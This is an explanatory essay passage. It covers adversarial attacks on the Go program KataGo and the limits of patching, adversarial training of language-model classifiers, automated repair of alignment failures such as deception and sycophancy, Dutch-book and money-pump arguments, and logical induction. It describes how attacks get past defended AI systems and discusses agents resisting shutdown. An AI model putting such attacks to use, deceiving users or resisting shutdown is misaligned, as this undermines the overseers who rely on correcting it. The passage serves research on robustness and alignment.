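Some of the clearest experimental evidence on patches comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. A program trained to do this won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

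Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, which starts a small fraction of training games from positions that arise in the attack. For the second, the researchers trained a defender against an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional neural network, which some people blamed for the weakness, with a different design called a vision transformer. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

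| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
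| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks used to build them. The defender from the ninth round lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries. But the researchers trained the separate adversary with less than 5% of the computing power they had used on that defender, and the gift attack with about 6% of the computing power used to train its victim. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack to the training games, but the May 2024 version still lost to a larger ring. Most of the rings look similar to a human player and are about equally easy to avoid.

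More search helped in some cases. At 4,096 steps per move, the separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps, but that did not stop the ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust defence, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

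KataGo had the correct objective, winning the game. The attackers, rather than KataGo, searched for variants of the blocked attack and found ones that exploited a flaw the training had not removed. The experiments therefore support the claim that patches often miss close variants of the failures they target, but they do not show what happens when the patched system itself has a reason to look for those variants.

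### Do larger models learn more from each patch?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied the size of the defended system much more widely. They trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on tasks such as recognising spam. An attacker then added apparently meaningless text to a message to make the model misclassify it. In each round of defence, the researchers created 200 new attacks against the current model and added examples of earlier and new attacks to its training data.

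Size alone did not reliably protect models from attacks. This training cut the success rate of attacks on several tasks from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection, but more computing power overall, because they use more to process each example.

The researchers also tried attacks that the models had not been trained on. Training against one strong method of choosing the extra text protected models of all sizes against a weaker method. When the attacker moved the text from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, no model resisted the attack reliably. The larger models' patches therefore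 generalised further, as Armstrong had hoped, but only to fairly similar attacks.

At any given model size, the attacker still had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computing power spent on training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate on the spam task by less than doubling its own computing power. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could reverse if the trend continues. Most of their results concern models that classify text, which have far fewer ways to go wrong than an agent that makes plans.

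### Automated repairs

More encouraging results come from language models that repair other language models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced several specific failures, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave a similar job to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They proposed training methods, applied each for about 30 minutes, and tried to improve results on three to five tests of each failure at once. If a method made no progress on one of the tests, it scored zero overall.

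For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. In almost every comparison, the repaired models also did better in conversations of up to five turns in which another language model invented new situations to provoke the failure. The methods still improved results on the unseen tests when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised against a single test, the improvement did not generalise. This fits Armstrong's idea that a system needs several different examples to learn the intended rule.

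Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the humans had to submit their ideas without testing and revising them, and the automated researchers' figure was the best of many attempts. The repairs also lowered scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

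The results differ from those in Go partly because the patches were tested differently. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the finished defences, while Chen and colleagues used a fixed test and a model that made up scenarios as it went along. A patch can handle most of the cases in tests like Chen's and still fail on cases that a determined search would find. The larger models also received the repair training themselves, so the results show that the methods work on larger models but not whether a repair lasts as a model becomes more capable. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

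In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, prepared about 2,400 training examples to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65% on simulated conversations covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Here the researchers chose the winning method by its score on the same kind of conversation, so the result is weaker evidence that the repair generalises. The approach also depends on knowing which failures to test for. Some may be too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have written a test, so the automated researchers would have nothing to optimise against until those failures became serious in a more capable model.

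## Dutch books and money pumps

Designers can repair only the failures that someone has noticed. Dutch books and money pumps provide a more general test, which is whether anyone could exploit the agent. An agent is exploitable if another party can make it a series of offers, each acceptable to it, that together leave it worse off whatever happens. The exploiter may know what the agent believes and wants, but must have no information about the world that the agent lacks, because, as Gustafsson points out, losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. If an agent can avoid such losses only by obeying some constraint on its probabilities or utilities, that looks like a general reason for the constraint.

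### Incoherent probabilities

Suppose an agent gives a statement A a probability of 0.4 and its negation 0.5. It will accept 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is false. If a bookmaker buys both, the agent receives 90 cents and must pay out $1 on one of them, so it loses 10 cents whether or not A is true. If its probabilities added up to more than 1, as in the earlier example about rain, it would lose by buying such tickets instead.

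According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's probabilities violate any axiom of probability, and it will buy or sell any bet at the price those probabilities imply, then some finite set of bets is sure to lose it money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The converse theorem is that if the agent's probabilities satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at the prices they imply can guarantee a loss. Each bet has an expected value of zero under the agent's probabilities, so any finite set of them does too, whereas a set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value. Without the converse, the Dutch book theorem would be a poor reason to obey the axioms, because agents that obeyed them might also face a guaranteed loss.

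Similar bets guarantee a loss for an agent whose probabilities for different statements are inconsistent. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an agent gives Q a probability of 0.6, and R a probability of 0.7 if Q is true. It should therefore give 0.42 to both being true, but it gives only 0.2. A bookmaker sells the agent ten tickets on Q for $6 and ten on R for $7, refunding the R tickets if Q is false. He also buys ten tickets on both being true from the agent for $2. Each winning ticket pays $1. The agent loses $4 if Q is false and $1 if Q is true, whether or not R is true.

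A second theorem concerns how beliefs change over time. Suppose the agent corrects its probability that both statements are true to 0.42, but plans to give R a probability of only 0.5 if it learns that Q is true. The bookmaker sells it a $1 ticket on R for 70 cents, refundable if Q is false, and a ticket that pays 20 cents if Q is true for 12 cents. If Q is false, the agent gets its 70 cents back and loses the 12. If Q is true, it makes 8 cents on the second ticket, but now thinks the first is worth only 50 cents and sells it back at that price, losing 20. Either way it is 12 cents poorer. To avoid every book of this kind, the agent must plan to adopt, on learning Q, the probability it already gave R on the condition that Q is true. This policy, called conditionalization, is what Bayes' rule prescribes.

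It is less clear why an agent that would accept such bets is irrational. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz says he knows of no satisfactory statement of that step. An agent can decline to gamble, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody sensible buys and sells at the same price, because a stranger who wants to bet may know something they don't. The theorem also implies that an agent is exploitable merely because it is unsure of a logical truth it has had no time to prove.

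Many defenders reply that the bets only reveal an inconsistency that was already there. The agent judges each bet acceptable, so it is committed to accepting the whole set, yet it can work out that the set is sure to lose. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider this the best version of the argument and note that it depends on the principle that someone who finds each bet in a package favourable must find the package favourable.

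### Circular preferences

Gustafsson gives an example of how preferences could become cyclic. Someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and in both cases prefers less sugar. But this person can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. The person therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

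Suppose an agent with these preferences has a cup of coffee with one lump of sugar. An exploiter offers to swap it for a cup with three lumps, and the agent accepts. He then offers a cup with two lumps for the one with three, and the agent accepts again. Finally, he offers a cup with one lump for the cup with two lumps plus a penny. The agent accepts, and now has the coffee it started with and a penny less. This assumes that the agent would pay a penny to have one lump rather than two, but a genuine preference should be worth some small sacrifice, and the exploiter could take anything else the agent cares about instead of money.

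An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. It would accept the last offer, so exchanging three lumps for two would leave it with one lump and a penny less. It presumably prefers three lumps to that, so it stops after the first exchange and keeps its money.

Foresight doesn't always help, though. Suppose the exploiter offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses, he will offer it two lumps in exchange for its one, and if it declines that, he will offer three. The agent would accept three lumps at the last step, so at the step before, it is in effect choosing between two lumps and three, and it would take two. At the start, then, it is choosing between two lumps and one lump minus a penny, so it pays the penny. It could have kept its coffee for free by refusing every offer. Lin made the same mistake when she paid $50 to prevent the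 stranger's visit.

A resolute agent would plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan, even though this means turning down three lumps at the last step when it would rather have them. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a related objection to money pumps, that an agent able to consider the full sequence of offers has an obvious way to avoid the loss. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice. He assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still get, regardless of earlier plans.

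Designers may not care whether sticking to a plan is rational in this sense, because they could build a machine that does it anyway. However, if sticking to a plan is an acceptable way to avoid exploitation, money pumps no longer show that circular preferences are irrational. Defenders of other unusual preferences, including those who want agents to ignore very small probabilities, could make the same argument.

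### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* extends this reasoning from circular preferences to expected utility. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, having lost three apples for nothing. To avoid ever losing fruit for nothing, she has to trade as if each kind of fruit had a consistent value relative to the others, and those values are the beginnings of a utility function.

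For gambles, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's problem. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin toss added, which cancels the game if it lands heads. Suppose a switch determines which option the agent will play, and is set to $1 million. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If the coin lands tails, it pays another penny to move it back. It would have done better to leave the switch alone. (An agent with foresight would keep the first penny. But if the switch started at $5 million, it would pay to prevent anyone from letting it change the setting later.)

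The full argument runs as follows:

- An agent gives up something it cares about and gains nothing if its preferences run in a circle, if it trades goods at inconsistent rates, or if it doesn't weigh gambles by consistent probabilities.
- More generally, any agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is liable to such losses.
- A sufficiently capable artificial agent will avoid them.
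- A sufficiently capable artificial agent will therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility.

Yudkowsky says that his examples are not proofs, and that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he thinks a machine will still look coherent to people if its mistakes are too subtle for them to notice.

Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the general claim about losses. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect expected utility with axioms and don't concern losses. The Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which shows that unless a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But Wald's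 theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments could fill this gap, although they need assumptions that a theorem doesn't. Gustafsson defends a money-pump argument for each of Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and something close to one for Continuity. Because his arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness, the dispute is largely about that axiom.

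### Incomplete preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one pot will make it prefer that pot. But Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and who still has none when a dollar is added to either. He calls this a preferential gap, and Completeness rules out such gaps.

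Suppose this agent owns the egg. An exploiter offers it the album in exchange, and it may accept, because it doesn't prefer the egg. He then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar, and it may accept that too. It has now paid a dollar for its own egg. But its preferences didn't require it to make either exchange, whereas the coffee drinker's did. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading away the egg, the agent would then keep the album, which its preferences allow. He shows that an agent that plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences can follow this policy without ever acting against those preferences.

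*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a general decision rule along these lines. At each step, the agent considers the plans it can still carry out. It removes every plan it likes less than another, and then any it ranks equal to one it has removed. It may follow any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another available plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule avoids both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they would merely permit, even under uncertainty. An agent that picks a new plan at each step also avoids these losses, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

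The rule violates Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open matter. Two agents with the same preferences may face the same choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar, but the rule forbids choosing the egg only if the agent used to own it. This is odd, but that agent would lose a dollar by ignoring its history, and following the rule is less demanding than being resolute, which requires the coffee drinker to act against a preference. Thornley also emphasises that the argument about artificial agents is a prediction, so a capable agent might still use the rule even if philosophers decided it was irrational.

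Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences do lead to avoidable losses. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't compare either with anchovy. A coin toss will give it mushroom or anchovy, and it can then exchange mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni. If it makes no exchange, it has an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. If it commits in advance to making whichever exchange comes up, it has an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, which seems better. But it now behaves as if it ranked anchovy between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell think that an agent that keeps making such improvements will end up with almost complete preferences.

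The agent might reply that it can refuse to exchange because it won't prefer the pizza it would get, however the coin lands. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reject the principle behind this reply in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They argue that an agent must prefer the gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes, even if it would have no preference once it knew the result.

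Because Petersen's rule compares whole plans, it would also choose the exchanges if the agent ranks gambles in this way. But Petersen denies that the rule completes the agent's preferences. If a mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. He also proves that some gaps in the agent's preferences always remain when it faces choices it didn't foresee, however many there are. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule just makes the agent settle everything at the start.

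The disagreement matters for the shutdown button because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being switched off. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one should have no reason to spend resources to change the time. That protection depends on how the agent behaves, so keeping its preferences incomplete would help little if it acted as though it had ranked the two.

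### Coherent but absurd

An agent can avoid every sure loss and still believe almost anything, because Dutch book arguments only restrict how its probabilities relate to one another. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 99% to the Moon being made of cheese and 1% to it not being. It will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Moon is made of cheese, and it will lose the money. But this isn't a Dutch book, because the ticket would pay if the agent were right. Similarly, a Dutch book argument couldn't persuade an agent with a dogmatic prior to give up its belief that disobedience leads to hell.

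Money pumps restrict behaviour even less unless we know what the agent cares about. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because the agent might value that history most. The coffee drinker who keeps exchanging cups may enjoy the exchanges. We can call the lost penny a mistake only if we assume that the agent cares about coffee and money but not about how it gets them.

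Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the original argument. She thinks coherence still pushes agents towards consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. The strength of this push presumably depends on how much an agent actually loses by being incoherent, which we can't work out from any theorem.

### Infinitely many bets

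The converse of the Dutch book theorem protects an agent only from finite sets of bets. McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, describes an infinite set that guarantees a loss for an agent with unbounded utility, even if its probabilities are perfectly coherent. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table uses the numbers given by Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, with wins and losses in units of utility:

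| Bet | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every bet has an expected value of 1. For example, bet 3 offers a 1/8 chance of winning 32 and a 1/4 chance of losing 12, which comes to 4 − 3 = 1. Yet an agent that accepts them all is certain to lose 1.

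The agent's first four bets together lose it 1 unless the first tails comes on toss 4, in which case it gains 79. Adding a fifth bet moves the prize to toss 5, which is half as likely to be the first tails, and raises it to 191. Each further bet also improves the agent's prospects, but once it has accepted them all, no toss is left on which it can win the prize. Because the prizes have to keep growing, the set of bets works only against an agent with unbounded utility. McGee concluded that in such situations "no rational plan of action is available".

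Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the trouble comes from the infinite number of choices. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every piece, but taking them all is a disaster. Eve's utility can be bounded, since there is only one apple. The principle behind Dutch book arguments, that a package of favourable bets must itself be favourable, therefore fails for infinite packages.

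If Eve makes all her choices at once, she should take some large finite number of pieces. No number is best, because one more would always be better, but nothing requires her to take them all. McGee's agent can likewise accept the first million bets and refuse the rest. If the offers come one at a time, Eve can plan to stop after a million pieces, but she will then have the same reason to take another. She is safe if she can bind herself to the plan. If she can't, and is sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she loses because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

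They add that a bookmaker could divide a version of McGee's bets among infinitely many people, so that nobody risks more than a dollar. Each person would then have a favourable bet even if their utility were bounded, and the bookmaker would still be certain to profit.

This is a good answer to McGee, but Arntzenius and colleagues also discuss a game with only two choices, where unbounded utility does seem to be the problem. Two lottery tickets, A and B, have random values with infinite averages. As with Lin's two tickets, once the agent learns what one is worth, the other is always worth more on average. In the first round, the agent learns A's value and can pay a cent to receive the value of B minus that of A. In the second round, it has forgotten A's value, learns B's, and can pay a cent to receive the value of A minus that of B. It pays both times, and because the two payoffs cancel out,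 it loses two cents.

The agent could avoid exploitation here too by binding itself to refuse, but an agent with bounded utility wouldn't need to. If the values are bounded, B can't be worth more than A on average while A is worth more than B. Gustafsson argues that agents that maximise expected utility and use foresight can avoid exploitation even in infinite series of offers. However, his version of expected utility theory covers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, which excludes these tickets.

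Lopez-Wild agrees that losing to McGee's bets isn't a sign of irrationality, but he thinks that some infinite sets of bets do reveal a mistake. Suppose God will choose one of infinitely many planets. An agent is certain of this, but gives each planet a probability of zero. It will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if God chooses any planet, and for each planet it will give away a ticket that pays $1 if God chooses that one. Whichever planet God chooses, the agent collects $1 and pays out $1, so it loses the $1 it paid for its own ticket. Its probabilities violate countable additivity, which says that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

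The two sets of bets differ in how much is at stake. The agent's running total on the planet bets never exceeds a fixed limit, while McGee's prizes grow without end. Lopez-Wild uses a theorem by the statistician David Freedman that covers infinite sets of bets only if such a limit exists. With that restriction, an agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if its probabilities violate countable additivity. He argues that unlimited stakes are unrealistic because any real gambler has a finite amount of cash. But a limit on cash doesn't limit the number of lives that might be at stake, so an agent that values every life equally could still face bets like McGee's.

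## Unexploitability for agents with limited computation

Coherent probabilities protect an agent from Dutch books only if the agent is logically omniscient, which means that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Suppose an agent has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π and assigns a 10% probability to that digit being a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that it is a 7 pays the agent 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The agent is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digits of π could not have been different.

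The bookmaker had done a longer calculation than the agent but had no extra information about the world. The agent violates the axioms of probability even if nobody bets, because they require it to be at least as confident in a statement as in anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the agent should be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

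More computing power helps with any particular digit, but no program can give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and probability 0 to every statement that arithmetic refutes. A bookmaker who knows the right proof can therefore make a sure profit from any program that assigns a probability to every arithmetical statement.

A real agent can meet a standard of unexploitability only if the standard limits what the exploiter can work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) does this by limiting the exploiter's computing time.

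### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices. On each day n, the agent posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. It will buy or sell shares in the statement at that price, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems, for example all those with a proof of at most n characters.

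The exploiters are programs called traders, which choose what to buy and sell based on the date and the prices so far. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means the time taken can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n^10. The computation can take longer each day, but the time it takes can't double every day.

On a given day, a trader has one possible net worth for each way of assigning "true" and "false" to statements that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the agent if its possible net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is an agent that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

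Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50 before then. From day 10 on, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the agent. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, a trader might buy ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. It pays $5 for shares that are worth at least $10 under every consistent assignment of truth values.

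The criterion rules out unlimited gains even when they are only possible, so it is stricter than a ban on sure losses. Suppose the agent's price for a statement that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute falls towards zero. A trader with one dollar can spend 50 cents when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents when it drops below 25, and so on, getting at least one share each time. It never risks more than its dollar, but there is no limit to how many shares it can buy, and they might all turn out to be worth $1. A logical inductor's price for such a statement therefore can't fall to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price settles at no less than a fixed constant times 2^(−K), where K is the statement's Kolmogorov complexity. This bound resembles the universal prior, although the criterion includes no explicit preference for simplicity.

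### How the algorithm sets its prices

The agent must set prices that account for trades that themselves depend on the prices. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the statement is true and worth buying, and at any other price it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

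Against a single trader, the agent can find safe prices with an adjustment rule. Given a list of prices, the rule raises each one by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, any share the trader buys must already be priced at $1, since otherwise the rule would have raised its price, and any share the trader sells must be priced at $0. Neither trade can make a profit. The agent can't always find these prices exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The trader's total gains therefore stay below $1.

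The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one firm to protect the agent from each of them. It numbers the traders, starts trader k on day k, and gives each trader copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget. Without these budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains.

The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b) in the firm. Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If some trader exploited the agent, its copy with a large enough budget would too, and the firm's possible gains would be unlimited. But the agent sets its prices so that the firm as a whole gains less than $1. So no polynomial-time trader exploits the agent.

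### Betting on the digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues consider, for each day n, the statement that a particular digit of π is a 7. They choose the digit's position with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digit is too far out for the agent to compute by day n. The statement itself is still short and easy to write down.

Suppose the agent always prices statement n at 15 cents on day n, and a trader sells shares at that price. If no program with the traders' resources can distinguish the digits from random ones, which seems likely but is unproved, about one share in ten will cost the trader $1, so it makes an average of 5 cents a share. To limit its possible losses, it stakes only a small part of its money at a time and waits for the deductive process to settle earlier digits before it sells more. This may take an extremely long time, but its gains have no limit. If the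 price were 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead. The agent's price for statement n on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process reaches a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $0 or $1.

The sum of the prices for the ten possible values of each digit must also approach $1, because otherwise a trader could keep making Dutch books against the agent.

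A bookmaker with enough computing power to find the digits can still take the agent's money. He buys at 10 cents when the digit is a 7 and sells at 10 cents when it is not. He profits on every trade, with an average of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 cents a digit. The agent is still a logical inductor, because no polynomial-time trader could make these trades.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that, for ordinary asset prices, neither the trader nor the market can be safe from every opponent. For any computable trader, there is a computable series of prices on which it never makes a profit. For example, suppose the price starts at 100 and always moves 10% against the trader. If the trader holds one share on the first day and bets against one share on the second, it loses 10 and then 9. But for any computable series of prices that moves every day,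 a trader that can run the program that generates the prices knows the next move and profits every day.

Designers who want an unexploitable agent therefore have to choose which class of traders it should resist. *Logical Induction* uses traders that run in polynomial time, mainly because that class is mathematically convenient. An agent that resists one class also resists any smaller class. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* adds that designers can get resistance to slower traders by using the agent's prices only from widely spaced days. If they use only days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the nth trade happens on day 2^n, so a trader whose running time is polynomial in the day number can spend time exponential in n preparing it.

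### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen conditions that people have proposed for good reasoning about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

The price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices also satisfy the axioms of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable statement at $0.

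A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it sees the proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but each successive input may take a million times longer. If the agent's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again. The price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof for input n is still far off. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

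A logical inductor is also well calibrated, in a limited sense. Among the statements it prices at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it settles at all. The proportion may not settle if, for example, statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group has its own unpredictable digit of π that makes all the statements in that group true or all of them false. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but after a large true group, nearly all the statements priced at 50 cents so far will have been true.

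Five of the seventeen conditions remain, and no algorithm could meet all seventeen. Suppose arithmetic proves every instance of a generalisation but not the generalisation itself. One might want an agent to become certain of the generalisation as it sees more instances. A logical inductor never does, because its final price for any unprovable statement is below $1. No computable method whose probabilities are coherent in the limit can become certain in every such case.

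So much follows from this one general requirement that we have good evidence it is a principled constraint. For example, the criterion gives a sensible answer about the digits of π without a rule written specifically for them.

### Early errors and untested actions

The logical induction criterion doesn't restrict what an agent believes on any particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited gains from a finite number of bad days. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs will be reasonable on the day it makes its most important decision.

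The limit that Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm places on a trader's gains is too high to be useful. The firm gains less than $1 and its copies' weighted losses total at most $2, so each copy's gains, multiplied by its weight, are less than $3. The copy of trader number 20 with a budget of $10 has a weight of 2^(−30), so it could win up to about $3.2 billion. Most traders have far higher numbers, and therefore higher limits, since there are about 10^30 different programs of 100 bits.

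The algorithm also finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

An agent could use these prices to predict what other agents will do. FairBot, a program studied in game theory, cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how a logical inductor could instead price the statement that its opponent will cooperate, and revise that price while the search for proofs continues.

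But good predictions are not enough for good decisions. Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.4 and going right gives 0.9. An agent estimates the reward of each action from bets that are cancelled if it takes a different action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader can bet that going left gives 0.4 and going right gives nothing. The agent then goes left, which cancels the trader's bets on going right, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bets the next day. The agent's beliefs meet the logical induction criterion, yet it never goes right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior fails in much the same way, because it never tests its belief that disobedience leads to hell.

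### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option from a finite list, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision.

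Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational, relative to a set of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- It has a reason to reject hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and in these tests the hypothesis must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

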